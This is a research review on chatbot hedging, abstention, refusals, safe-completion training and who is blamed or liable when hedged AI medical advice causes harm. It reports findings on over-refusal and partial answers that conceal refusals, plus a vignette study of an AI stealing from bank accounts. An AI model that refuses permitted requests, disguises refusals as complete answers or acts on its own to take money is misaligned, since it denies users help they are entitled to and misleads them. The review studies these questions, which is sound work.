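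Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, looked for signs that doctors in two Chinese hospitals were deferring to a chatbot. The chatbot, PreA, interviewed patients before they saw a specialist, then wrote the specialist a report with preliminary diagnoses and suggested tests. The trial included 2,069 patients and 111 specialists, who spent about 15 seconds reading each report. The researchers then tested whether a computer could distinguish notes by doctors who had received a PreA report from notes by doctors who hadn't. The computer did little better than chance. Tao and colleagues consider this compelling evidence that doctors did not simply adopt the chatbot's conclusions.

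This is only somewhat reassuring, because copying would leave no trace in the notes if the chatbot mostly reached the same conclusions the doctors would have reached alone. Its diagnoses substantially agreed with the doctors' in two-thirds of cases, and most of the remaining notes had no diagnosis to compare. Of the 111 doctors, 63 named the preliminary diagnoses as one of PreA's most valuable features, so many doctors were probably using them. The trial did not isolate cases in which the chatbot was wrong, which are the ones that matter for over-reliance. The word "preliminary" is a mild hedge, but the researchers did not test its effect.

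Ordinary users may also be more selective than the personal-advice trial suggests. Yun and Bickmore (2025) surveyed 297 people about how they looked for health information online. Of the 63 who used chatbots, about 48% said they had followed the advice and about 19% said they had checked it against another source. Both rates were lower than those for search engines, health websites, forums or social media. Perhaps some users saw no reason to check advice they did not intend to follow. The sample of chatbot users was small, and the survey covered all the answers they had received, hedged or not.

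### Deference after a hedge

The strongest effects came from answers that committed to one conclusion, so they are better evidence that people defer to AI than that people still defer when an answer is hedged. Kim and colleagues did test hedged answers in their experiment, and found that first-person hedges reduced over-reliance but did not eliminate it.

How much hedges could help in other settings depends on why people defer. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that people may trust the AI, that having an answer may make it seem easier to commit to one, or that fluent wording may suppress the doubt that would make them pause. If trust is the main cause, "I'm not sure, but I think the turtle is grey" should bring back some of the "I don't know" answers. If having an answer is enough, the hedge might change very little, because people would still have "grey" to write down. Their experiments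 cannot distinguish between these explanations, but repeating them with hedged answers would help. A chatbot that abstained would give people nothing to copy, but it would also give them no help.

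## What happens when the AI hands the decision back

Learning that an AI has withheld its judgment can change what people decide, and not always for the better. So an AI that stays silent on its doubtful cases may prevent over-reliance but still lead people to worse decisions than they would have made alone.

### When the model defers

When an AI answers the cases it handles well and leaves the rest to a person, researchers call it selective prediction. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea to Chow's 1970 work on classifiers that could reject a case instead of guessing. In a simple version, the AI gives each case a score between 0 and 1 and withholds its prediction when the score falls in a range where people tend to do better than the AI. Widening the range usually reduces the AI's errors but gives people more work.

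The expected accuracy of the person and the AI together is

(1 − *d*) × *A* + *d* × *H*

where *d* is the share of cases the AI hands over, *A* is its accuracy on the cases it keeps, and *H* is people's accuracy on the cases they receive. Suppose an AI keeps 80% of cases and gets 95% of them right, and people get 70% of the others right. Together they are right 90% of the time. Researchers usually take *H* from decisions that people made earlier, with no AI involved. If the news that the AI had deferred lowered *H* to 60%, the true figure would be 88%, and the simulation would miss the difference.

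*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption with 259 clinicians in nine US states. Each clinician read nine cases based on real hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, which often results from pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). A patient can have several of these conditions or none, so the clinicians had to decide separately whether to give antibiotics, diuretics and steroids.

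The clinicians handled the first three cases without AI. In the other six, an AI scored how likely each cause was. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every score. For the other 134, the system hid the scores most likely to mislead, about nine in ten of which were wrong, and displayed "the model defers to you" instead. Before continuing, these clinicians had to confirm that a deferral meant the AI might or might not have predicted the condition, and that they should make their own assessment.

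The results below cover only the conditions for which the AI's predictions were mostly wrong.

| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treatment given to patients who did not need it | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Treatment not given to patients who needed it | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Correct diagnoses | 63% | 53% | 62% |

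Withholding the AI's wrong predictions stopped the extra overtreatment but not the extra undertreatment. Clinicians missed needed treatments as often when the AI deferred as when it gave a wrong prediction, and significantly more often than when they worked without it. Jabbour and colleagues point out that undertreatment may be the more harmful error in this illness.

The evidence on overall accuracy is weaker. The fall from 62% to 55% was not statistically significant, and the researchers compared each AI group only with the cases handled without AI, so they did not directly test whether 55% was better than 50%. Diagnostic accuracy, the main outcome they had named in advance, recovered almost completely, but the pattern of errors changed. Clinicians missed 46% of the conditions that patients had, up from 39% without AI, and wrongly diagnosed 21% of those that patients did not have, down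 from 28%. Neither change was significant, but both would be expected if a deferral made people more willing to rule a condition out.

The researchers offer two explanations. Clinicians may have read "defers" as a sign that the condition was absent, even though they had passed the check. Passing shows that they could pick out the right definition, but not that they kept it in mind six cases later. The other explanation is availability bias, the tendency to judge something more likely because it comes to mind easily. If the screen shows scores for pneumonia and heart failure but none for COPD, a clinician may think mainly about the first two.

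The study has other limits. It used written cases in an online survey, so nobody's health depended on the answers. The researchers also suggest that more training might have prevented the problem. The cases without AI always came first, so practice or tiredness could also have affected the comparison. When the AI deferred, the rate of missed treatments rose from 30% to 43% among clinicians who had never used such tools at work, but only from 35% to 37% among those who had. However, the clinicians who had used them were also older and included more doctors, and the study was too small to test the difference.

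The benefit of good predictions on other conditions probably still outweighed the undertreatment on the deferred ones. For the conditions the AI mostly judged correctly, clinicians' treatment accuracy was 76% without AI and 83% with a system that sometimes deferred. Weighting the results by how many of the AI's predictions fell into each set of conditions gives a rough overall accuracy of 73% with no AI, 75% with every prediction shown and 77% with deferral.

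This depends on the system deferring in the right cases. The researchers used the patients' true diagnoses, which no working system has, to decide which predictions to hide. Current models are also inconsistent about abstaining. *CLEAR* (2026) gave GPT-5.2 clinical cases in which none of the listed answers was correct. The model abstained in over half of them when abstaining meant rejecting all the options, but in only a quarter when it meant choosing "I don't know".

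### When a deferral helps

Bondi and colleagues found a more encouraging result with photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti. Wind and heat often trigger the cameras, so volunteers sort through many empty pictures. An AI that deferred to people on 1% of all the pictures would reduce the number needing human review from about 109,000 a month to about 1,000.

The researchers showed 198 people 80 of the photographs on which the AI had deferred, and asked whether each contained an animal. People were right 58.4% of the time when they saw no message about the AI, and 61.9% when told only that it had deferred, a significant improvement. Seeing the AI's doubtful prediction made them less accurate on average, because they lost more accuracy when it was wrong than they gained when it was right.

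The researchers suspect that people took the message as a warning that the picture was difficult, and looked harder. They did not record how long people spent on each picture, so this is a guess. If it is right, it may explain why the two experiments disagree. Looking harder can reveal a distant zebra, but it may not help much with an ambiguous chest X-ray. The photograph task also had only one question per picture, so when the AI deferred, nothing else on the screen could distract people. In the hospital cases, the AI answered some questions about a patient and not others. A chatbot that discussed ACE inhibitors in detail but declined to comment on water tablets would be more like the hospital system.

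Even with the helpful message, people did not do very well. Individual volunteers are right about 96% of the time on the full collection, but the AI had handed over the hardest pictures. The researchers had also chosen the 80 pictures so that the AI's predictions were right for only half. On the pictures the AI got wrong, people who did not see its prediction were right only 50.5% of the time, which is close to chance. A person's overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to their accuracy on the cases an AI hands over.

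### Who finds silence a relief

Abstention can make an AI more useful to people who are confident in their own judgment. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had 455 people make eight decisions about things like credit cards and retirement savings. Participants chose an answer, saw any advice from the AI, and could then change their answer. The AI advised one group every time. For the other group, it displayed "No advice available" on two decisions the researchers had picked at random. This group had read that the AI advised only when it judged its input would help.

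Both groups received advice on the last two decisions. Among people who rated their own financial skills highly, those whose AI had earlier abstained took this advice 53.3% of the time, compared with 38.2% of those whose AI had always advised. Among everyone else, the rate was 68.1% after abstentions and 73.4% without them, a difference that could be due to chance.

The confident group also found the task less demanding when the AI sometimes kept quiet. They rated their mental burden at 2.14 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.64 when it always advised. The less confident group rated theirs at 2.81 either way. When the AI keeps quiet, people don't have to compare its opinion with their own, but less confident people still have to solve a problem they were hoping for help with.

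Wolczynski and colleagues conclude that this relief explains why the confident group was more willing to take advice, but they estimate that reduced burden accounted for only about 2.3 percentage points of the increase. Something else must explain most of it, perhaps annoyance with the AI that always advised. On two decisions, that AI recommended one good option even to people who had already chosen another good one. The researchers looked for signs that such disagreements put confident people off and found none, though the confident group had only 115 participants.

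People's confidence predicted how they responded to abstention, but how well they did on the questions before seeing any advice did not. The experiment measured how people used later advice, not how well they decided when the AI abstained. It still suggests that the users who most need an answer gain the least when they don't get one. The clinicians whose AI sometimes deferred also rated their cases as slightly harder (1.27 on a four-point scale) than the cases they handled without AI (1.17).

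### Refusals

In everyday use, people see a refusal more as a failure than as a sign of care. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people answers to 18 general questions. Some answers were true, and others were false answers the researchers had generated on purpose. For most participants, the AI refused two or four of the questions.

People were most satisfied with true answers and least satisfied with refusals. They preferred false answers to refusals even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. Refusals without a reason scored about 1.2 out of 5. Adding a short reason, such as that the AI had found conflicting information, raised the score to 1.9 when the AI refused two questions, but made no significant difference when it refused four.

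Refusing some questions did not make people trust the AI's other answers more. Participants rated those answers as no more accurate than the answers of an AI that never refused. In one sense they were right, because the researchers had decided which questions the AI would refuse, and about half of its remaining answers were still false. But participants had no way to know this at the start.

These ratings matter because developers train models on people's preferences. A company that maximised only satisfaction could replace honest refusals with false answers. The people most likely to push a company towards false answers may also be the easiest to mislead. Participants who strongly disliked uncertainty rated the refusing systems worse overall and were less able to tell true answers from false ones.

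### Partial answers

People respond much better to a vague reply than to a refusal. *Let Them Down Easy!* reports an experiment in which 480 people rated a total of 3,840 pairs of questions and replies. The researchers gave participants an innocent or harmful motive for each question. For example, someone asking for classic jokes might be compiling a light-hearted book or looking for material to offend people. The AI then answered fully, refused flatly, refused with a reason, offered a related topic, or gave general information without usable detail.

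People liked full answers best, whatever motive they had been assigned. Partial answers came next, and reduced negative perceptions by more than half compared with flat refusals. The researchers recommend partial answers as a way for AI systems to stay safe without frustrating people.

But the experiment measured only how people felt about the replies, which they rated for qualities such as helpfulness, satisfaction and frustration. Nobody had to use a reply to decide anything. The participants were also playing a part, so those who received vague information about jokes didn't miss out on anything they needed. Someone with a sore back might rate a pleasant paragraph about NSAIDs and kidneys highly and still not know whether to take the tablet.

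People may like partial answers partly because they conceal the refusal. The partial answers didn't say that the AI was refusing, and the researchers describe the result as an illusion of compliance. Someone who receives a flat refusal knows to look elsewhere, but someone who receives a partial answer may think they have learned all the AI could tell them. No experiment has compared what people do after each kind of reply, which would be a much better test than asking which one they prefer.

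The researchers tested nine models, which seldom gave partial answers unprompted and used them less often than other ways of declining. They also tested six reward models, which often ranked the partial answer lowest, so training may be discouraging a style that users like. Whether this is a mistake depends on whether the missing detail would have been dangerous or merely useful.

### OpenAI's safe completions

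OpenAI has changed how it trains its models to handle risky questions, partly to avoid flat refusals. Its earlier models learned to either comply fully or refuse, depending on what the user seemed to intend. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* how easily this went wrong. When they asked OpenAI's o3 model for technical details about igniting fireworks, it answered in full if the question resembled an engineering exercise, but refused if slightly different wording made the same request sound more suspicious.

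The newer method, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, judges the answer instead of the user. The model learns to choose between three kinds of reply. It answers harmless questions directly, gives only general guidance where details could be dangerous, and declines the rest with a brief reason and an alternative. During training, each reply to a safety-related question earns a reward of

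*r* = *h* × *s*

where *h* is how helpful the reply is and *s* is how well it follows the safety rules, both from 0 to 1. Suppose a detailed but dangerous reply scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety. Its reward is 0. A flat refusal might score 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1, and a refusal that suggests a safe way forward might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. Because the two scores are multiplied, the model cannot earn much by being only safe or only helpful.

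To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise similar models, one with refusals and one with safe completions, and gave them about 9,000 safety-related questions drawn from ChatGPT. The model trained on safe completions was safer on questions that could serve either good or bad purposes, and about equally safe on the rest. OpenAI also reports that the method made replies more helpful and the remaining unsafe ones less severe.

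When asked the fireworks question, GPT-5 said plainly that it would not give the technical details. It pointed to the relevant safety standards and the manufacturer's data, and offered to draft a list of questions for a supplier. This is much more useful than a vague paragraph, because the user learns what is missing and where to find it. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method with a similar aim, which keeps a model's refusals in place while adding explanations and constructive alternatives.

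As with partial answers, there is little evidence about what users do afterwards. The graders judged how useful each reply seemed for the user's stated goal, but did not follow anyone who received it. The method was also designed to address misuse, such as someone trying to build a weapon, rather than a person who asks an innocent question about painkillers and can't tell which part of the answer applies to them.

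### Options without a recommendation

A chatbot can also answer in full but leave the choice open by listing several possibilities. Doctors do something similar with a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. The list is supposed to stop them from settling on one explanation too soon.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) compared such lists with other kinds of AI answer. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each, with scans. One group had no AI. The others saw GPT-4 output in one of three forms: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, the five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

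| What the radiologists saw | Change in accuracy compared with no AI | How often they gave the AI's main diagnosis when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | +5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| List of five diagnoses | +2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | 30% |

Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 9.7 percentage points more accurate than those who saw the list. The researchers suggest that doctors can check the reasoning, whereas a list of five conditions can look complete and discourage them from considering others. When the AI's first suggestion was wrong, radiologists who saw the list gave that diagnosis more than twice as often as those who saw the other formats, despite seeing alternatives.

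The gap between the list and the step-by-step reasoning may be smaller than it looks. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step. Its first suggestion on the list was right in 65%, although the list included the right answer in 80%. The list was still worse after the researchers adjusted for whether the AI's output was correct. But they found no significant benefit from the reasoning when they looked only at cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format. The difference between the reasoning and the list was also no longer significant after they adjusted for the radiologists' experience and other characteristics. And because GPT-4 made its mistakes on different cases in each format, some of its wrong diagnoses may have been more tempting than others.

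GPT-4 had also put the most likely diagnosis first in the list, which amounts to a recommendation. The experiment is therefore evidence that a ranked list can encourage deference, but it doesn't show what would happen if an AI gave several options equal weight. Users might follow such a list less, or they might still treat the first option as the AI's choice.

### What it costs to decide

These experiments mostly measured accuracy, but a decision can also hurt the person who makes it. The clearest evidence comes from families deciding whether to withdraw life support, a far more painful choice than most people bring to a chatbot.

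In *Tragic Choices*, Botti, Orfali and Iyengar (2009) studied parents in France and the United States whose babies had died after doctors withdrew treatment. In France the doctors had usually made the decision, while in the United States the parents had. The American parents tended to report more guilt and doubt. The two countries differ in many other ways, so the researchers also ran experiments in which people imagined being in the parents' situation. Those who had to choose felt worse than those whose doctor made the same choice for them, seemingly mainly because they felt they had personally caused the outcome.

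People disliked having to make the decision, but they were still reluctant to give it up and resented losing the right to make it. Taking a decision away from someone is therefore not a simple way to relieve the burden of making it.

A recommendation is a possible compromise, since the doctor shares the responsibility but the family can still say no. *Are Physicians' Recommendations to Limit Life Support Beneficial or Burdensome?* (White, Evans and colleagues, 2009) reports a study in which 169 people who were making decisions for critically ill patients watched two videos of a doctor discussing life support with a family. The videos were the same except that the doctor gave a recommendation in only one of them. Of the viewers, 56% preferred the recommendation, 42% preferred none and 2% found both equally acceptable.

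They also gave conflicting reasons, disagreeing about whether such advice is part of a doctor's job and whether it would leave the family with less regret or more. White and colleagues conclude that doctors should ask families whether they want a recommendation. The study measured preferences, so it doesn't show which families coped better afterwards.

### Respect or abandonment

Doctors and ethicists have long disagreed about whether withholding a recommendation respects patients or abandons them. One argument for withholding it is that many medical choices depend on what the patient values. A doctor knows more about the risks of an operation, but not about how much pain a patient would accept for another year of life. Advice from an authority can also be hard to resist. In *The Role of Physicians' Recommendations in Medical Treatment Decisions*, Gurmankin, Baron and colleagues (2002) gave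 people imaginary medical choices and found that a doctor's recommendation could lead them to reject the option they would otherwise have preferred, even when that option was better for their health.

Franz Ingelfinger, a former editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, made the opposite case in *Arrogance* (1980). He was an expert on the oesophagus and developed cancer there. Colleagues sent conflicting advice about further treatment, which left him and his family confused and distressed. They were relieved when a friend suggested that he needed a doctor, meaning someone who would take charge of the decision. Ingelfinger concluded that a doctor who only lays out the options and tells the patient to choose fails in a duty. If even a specialist felt this way, lack of knowledge cannot be the only reason people want a recommendation.

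Quill and Brody (1996), in *Physician Recommendations and Patient Autonomy*, argue that doctors need not choose between neutrality and control. Doctors who hide their opinion to avoid influencing patients also deprive them of experience they could use. Quill and Brody would have doctors say what they recommend and why, listen to the patient's reasons, and leave the final choice to the patient. This seems right where patients feel able to disagree, but it does not fully answer the worry about authority, because a patient may accept a recommendation without raising an objection.

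The charge of abandonment is weaker against a chatbot in one way, because a user who wants a recommendation can usually get one by asking again. In a small experiment in *Demands Are All You Need*, models hedged far less on questions of opinion when the prompt demanded a straight answer. But the demand adds no information about the user's situation. Someone who replies "just tell me" to "only you can decide" may get a firm answer about ibuprofen without having said which tablets they take.

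## Who is blamed when hedged advice goes wrong

Suppose a chatbot answers the question about ibuprofen with "It's probably fine with your tablets, but I'm not a doctor and the decision is yours." The user takes ibuprofen for two weeks. One of their blood-pressure tablets contains a diuretic, and the combination damages their kidneys. It can look as if no one is responsible, because the user only did what the chatbot suggested, the developer left the decision to the user, and nobody can hold a chatbot to account as they could a pharmacist.

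### The argument that no one is responsible

Philosophers commonly set two conditions for moral responsibility. People must have had enough control over what happened, and they must have known, or been able to find out, that it could happen. Kiener (2025) describes the worry that nobody meets these conditions when an AI system is hard to control and understand. Applied to the painkiller case, the argument runs as follows:

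1. A person is responsible for a harm only if they had enough control over it and could have known about the danger.
2. The user had control, because they chose to take the ibuprofen, but could not have known that the answer was wrong.
3. The developer knew that some answers would be wrong, but did not control this decision, which it had left to the user.
4. The chatbot produced the answer, but a chatbot cannot be responsible for anything.
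5. Nobody else was involved.
6. Therefore no one is responsible.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but the claims about the user and the developer are hard to combine. The developer has the best excuse if it gave the user a real choice and the information needed to make it. A reply that included the warning "avoid ibuprofen if the leaflet for any of your tablets mentions a diuretic" would come close to doing that, but then the user could have known about the danger and is at least partly responsible. If the only caveat was that the chatbot is not a doctor, the user may well have been unable to spot the error, but the developer did not give them a real choice.

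Not knowing is an excuse only if it was reasonable not to find out. When every answer carries the same disclaimer, checking them all can take more effort than it's worth, so someone who didn't ring a pharmacist may have acted reasonably. It would be harder to excuse someone who ignored a specific warning about diuretics.

The developer also knows more than the argument suggests. If a million people ask about ibuprofen and 1% of the replies are harmful, each user faces a small risk that they cannot see. The developer can expect about 10,000 harmful replies without knowing who will receive them. It can reduce that number somewhat by training the model to ask which tablets people take. Its disclaimer counts against it in one respect, because it shows that the developer expected mistakes.

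The argument is stronger for machines that keep changing as they learn. Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that the makers and operators of learning machines cannot in principle predict what the machines will do, and so cannot be held responsible for it. People usually hold the operator of an ordinary machine responsible if the machine behaved as its manual describes, but not if it did something the manual never mentioned. A chatbot's disclaimer is too general to work well as a manual. "I can make mistakes" covers every possible fault, so by this test the user would be responsible for all of them.

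A chatbot will predictably give some wrong answers about medicines, even though nobody can predict every reply it will give. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) makes a similar point about aviation and pharmaceuticals, where investigators can rarely trace every cause of a harm but can still hold people responsible for decisions about design, deployment and oversight.

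Some philosophers also dispute the claim that a chatbot cannot be responsible. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard argues that technology creates no responsibility gap, because responsibility is a flexible process that can extend to new kinds of technology. Killoran and Park think that AI cannot be responsible, since it has no intentions or moral understanding and cannot make amends. They would still study why people blame it, because complaints such as "I couldn't change what it decided" can show what went wrong. Even if Tigard is right, calling the chatbot responsible would get the injured user little more than an apology, because a chatbot cannot pay for treatment.

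### No one, the wrong person or several people

It is easy to confuse the argument that no one is responsible with two other complaints, which have different remedies.

| Complaint | What it would mean in the painkiller case | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| No one is responsible | Neither the user nor the developer could reasonably have prevented the harm | Compensation that does not depend on fault |
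| The wrong person gets the blame | The developer could have prevented the harm, but people blame the user | Evidence of what each of them knew and controlled |
| Several people are responsible | The developer, the company that built the app and the user could each have prevented the harm | A way to divide the cost so that none of them escapes it |

The third complaint is close to what philosophers call the problem of many hands. *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, an encyclopedia entry, explains that when people and technology share a task, it is harder to tell who is responsible for the result. A chatbot's answer may depend on the people who rated its training examples, the developer who trained it and the company that wrote its instructions. But someone can be responsible even when it is hard to tell who. Kiener argues that AI often leads to "responsibility abundance", in which many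 people are responsible for the same harm. On this view, the fact that a user could have read the leaflet doesn't reduce the responsibility of a developer that could have made its model ask one more question.

Madeleine Elish says a person who wrongly takes the blame is in a "moral crumple zone", named after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The user in the painkiller case fits this description if the disclaimer left the decision to them without giving them the means to make it. Someone who ignored a clear warning fits it less well.

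Responsibility also involves more than blame, and philosophers distinguish four responsibility gaps that can occur separately. In a culpability gap, nobody can fairly be blamed. In a moral accountability gap, people cannot explain what they or the system did, and in a public accountability gap, officials cannot explain a decision to citizens. An active responsibility gap arises earlier, when people don't recognise or accept a duty to prevent harm. Hedged advice seems most likely to create this last gap, because the developer may assume that users will check the answer while users assume that the developer already has.

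A few philosophers think some responsibility gaps are good. Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that people can sometimes benefit from leaving painful choices to machines. Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, distinguishes this position from denying that the gaps exist and from wanting to do something about them. Research on parents and life support suggests that relief from a painful choice can be valuable, but a chatbot that tells users "only you can decide" does not provide that relief.

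In the painkiller case, the developer could have foreseen this kind of harm and made it less likely, so the claim that no one is responsible looks weak. It is more plausible that people will blame the user for something the developer was better placed to prevent. Experiments on how people assign blame can help show whether they do.

### Where the AI's share of the blame goes

In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in lawsuits over accidental losses of $100,000. Each person judged two of four cases. They first divided the fault among the victim, the AI's user, the company that deployed the AI, and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that the AI could not legally be at fault, and the jurors divided the fault again among the other three.

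About 36% of the jurors gave the AI some fault in at least one case. Three of them started with the same division in a case about a leaked manuscript, but ended with different ones:

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors, first division | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| First juror, second division | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second juror, second division | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
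| Third juror, second division | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The first juror gave the AI's whole share of the blame to the company. The second raised everyone's share in proportion, and the third blamed the victim and the user more and the company less.

If the company should take on all of the AI's share of the fault, some blame was misplaced in 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI (73%). If raising everyone's share in proportion is acceptable, the figure falls to 26 of 95 (27%). The higher figure therefore depends on a moral assumption that Nguyen and colleagues do not fully endorse. The study also had no group that divided the fault a second time with the AI still included, so some participants may have changed their answers just because they reconsidered.

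In all four cases, the user and the victim were different people. Someone harmed by a chatbot's advice about their own tablets is both user and victim, so any blame shifted to either would fall on them.

In one case, a man with obesity asked a friend for help, and the friend got a diet plan from an AI. The plan included a caution much like those in hedged answers, telling anyone with a kidney condition to consult a doctor first. The friend also suggested a weekly fast. The man knew he had a kidney condition but ignored the caution, and the fasting damaged his kidneys. Once the AI was no longer part of the case, jurors assigned the man 64% of the fault on average.

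That figure does not measure the effect of the caution. Every juror who judged the case saw the caution, and the researchers had designed the story so that the diet itself was harmless. But they presented the caution as a reason the man should have been careful and could have avoided the harm. Across the four cases, jurors generally gave more fault to people and companies they thought could and should have prevented the loss. When one party ranked above another on these judgments, it received at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons, compared with 58% when the researchers shuffled the shares of fault. A caution could therefore increase a user's share of the blame by making the harm look easier to avoid.

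One juror at first blamed the man entirely because he had ignored the advice to see a doctor. The juror later moved 10% of the fault to the company, reasoning that it could have trained the AI to ask about existing conditions. By then the juror had learned that even a small share of fault could make the company pay most of the damages, which may have influenced the change. Such changes were rare. Among jurors who learned about rules that make compensation jump at a certain level of fault, 10 of 258 judgments crossed that level, compared with 3 of 131 among jurors who learned about rules without such jumps.

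### How much blame an adviser takes

An AI that only gives advice can still reduce the blame placed on the person who acts on it. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, had 746 people read about a driver whose AI assistant could give spoken warnings or make the steering wheel vibrate. When the car crashed, people rated the driver 28 points less responsible on a 200-point scale if the assistant had been switched on. They rated the assistant 47 points more responsible if it had been on, but still much less responsible than the driver. When the driver avoided a crash, the assistant got about as much credit as the driver.

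Another 194 people read about a warning device without AI, and the researchers found no significant shift of responsibility in their main analysis. People seem to treat an AI adviser as more than a tool, even though most participants called it one. But the experiment varied whether the driver avoided the crash, not whether the assistant's warning was correct, so it provides little evidence about bad advice.

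An AI may still take less of the blame than a human colleague would. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) ran four studies with about 1,800 people in total. Participants read about a mistake by a bank's loan team, in which an employee worked with either an AI or another person. They rated the employee as 7 to 14 points more responsible, on a 100-point scale, when the teammate was an AI. They did so even when they imagined being the employee. The researchers suggest this is because people see an AI as less free to choose its actions. The researchers did not register their plans in advance, but the effect appeared in all four studies.

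These results are compatible with Longin and colleagues' finding because the comparisons differ. A driver with an AI adviser is blamed less than a driver without one, while an employee with an AI teammate is blamed more than one with a human teammate. Chatbot users could therefore be blamed more than if a pharmacist had given them the same advice.

However, that difference may not affect how severely people punish someone. Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, gave 633 Americans money that they could spend to fine people who had kept all of a payment instead of sharing it with a charity. Participants spent an average of 5.4 points when the person had received no advice, 4.3 when the person had followed advice to be selfish, and 6.1 when the person had ignored advice to share. These amounts did not differ significantly between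 AI and human advice, although participants held people about 2 points more responsible, out of 100, for following an AI than a human.

This experiment suggests that following advice reduces punishment and ignoring it increases punishment, although the people in it were selfish, not mistaken. A hedged answer can have both effects for the same user. Someone who reads "it's probably fine, but ask your pharmacist" and takes the ibuprofen without asking has followed the first half of the advice and ignored the second. People may judge that user differently depending on which half they notice.

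Blame also depends on who seems to have chosen the harmful act. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) had about 160 people read one of three stories in which an AI stole money from bank accounts. When the user had ordered the theft, people blamed the user more, rating the user 87 out of 100 and the AI 47. When the user had only asked the AI to make money, people blamed the AI more, rating it 74 and the user 50. Ratings were similar to these last two when the AI had also chosen the goal.

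Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and the person carried out the theft. Participants saw the person as more of a cause than the AI, even when the person did exactly what the AI had done in the original story. Medical advice is closer to this reversed version, because the chatbot suggests and the user acts. But people may be more forgiving of an honest mistake about a painkiller than of a bank robbery.

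People blame companies when they have the option. When Carro and Lagnado added a developer to the story, participants saw the developer as a major cause and the user as less of a cause than before, but did not change their view of the AI. *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (2025) reports a similar result for medical advice. In that experiment, 122 students read about "Dr. AI", which recommended a dangerous home cure for a cold. Several patients were hospitalized and one died. On a scale from 1 to 100, the students gave the company 70 for responsibility, the AI 49 and the patients 43.

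These averages add up to 162 because the students rated each party separately. This fits Kiener's view that several people can be responsible for the same harm without dividing a fixed amount between them. The mock jurors had to make their figures add up to 100%, so they could blame the user more only by blaming someone else less. Courts often divide damages this way, but the method can make one party's responsibility seem to reduce another's. The patients received a fair amount of blame even though the Dr. AI story mentioned no hedge or disclaimer for them to ignore.

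The Dr. AI experiment mainly tested the effect of wording. Half the students read that Dr. AI "made an error", and the other half that it had "generated" the recommendation. Average ratings hardly differed between the two groups, and the researchers found effects only when they accounted for each student's experience with AI. Less experienced students assigned the AI a larger share of the responsibility when the wording made it sound like a person. This is weak evidence that describing a chatbot as a person protects its maker.

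### Feeling less responsible and accepting errors

A sense of responsibility may also affect whether people catch a mistake before it does harm. In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues had 200 people judge whether each of twelve cars was worth more than $15,000. Participants gave an answer, saw an AI's recommendation and could then change their answer. The researchers made the AI wrong half the time. On average, participants switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one about once, and from a wrong answer to the AI's right one 0.6 times.

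People who considered the AI more responsible for the decisions were more likely to accept its errors. The correlation was 0.32 for harmful changes and 0.19 for helpful ones, and only the link with harmful changes remained significant after the researchers accounted for trust and other factors. Matschak and colleagues think that people check less carefully when they feel less answerable for the result. But participants rated the AI's responsibility after they had finished, so some may have considered it responsible because they had followed it often.

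If the researchers are right, reminding users that a decision is theirs could make them more careful. Matschak and colleagues suggest the message "Final decision authority remains with you", but they did not test it. If such a message led people to check answers they were able to check, that would be a good argument for disclaimers. If a user can't tell which tablets contain a diuretic, though, the message might only make them easier to blame afterwards.

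None of these studies varied a hedge or disclaimer, so they cannot show whether either one shifts blame to the user. Researchers could test this directly by giving participants the same story about harmful advice with no caution, a standing disclaimer, or a specific warning that the user could have acted on. Participants would rate the blame for the user and for the company separately. If the standing disclaimer increased blame for the user as much as the specific warning did, people would be blaming users for ignoring a caution that did almost nothing to help them avoid the harm.

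## What disclaimers do to legal liability

In a lawsuit, the disclaimer "This is not medical advice" can serve as a term of the contract between the user and the developer, a warning about a danger, evidence of what a reasonable reader would have believed, or a claim about what the product is for. A court can accept it for one purpose and reject it for another, so its effect depends on what the injured person has to prove.

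### Terms of use

In its US terms of December 2024, OpenAI told users to evaluate output for accuracy and not to treat it as a substitute for professional advice. It also capped its liability at $100 or the amount the user had paid in the previous 12 months, whichever was greater. Someone who had paid $20 a month for a year and then suffered kidney damage costing $100,000 could recover at most $240 under that clause.

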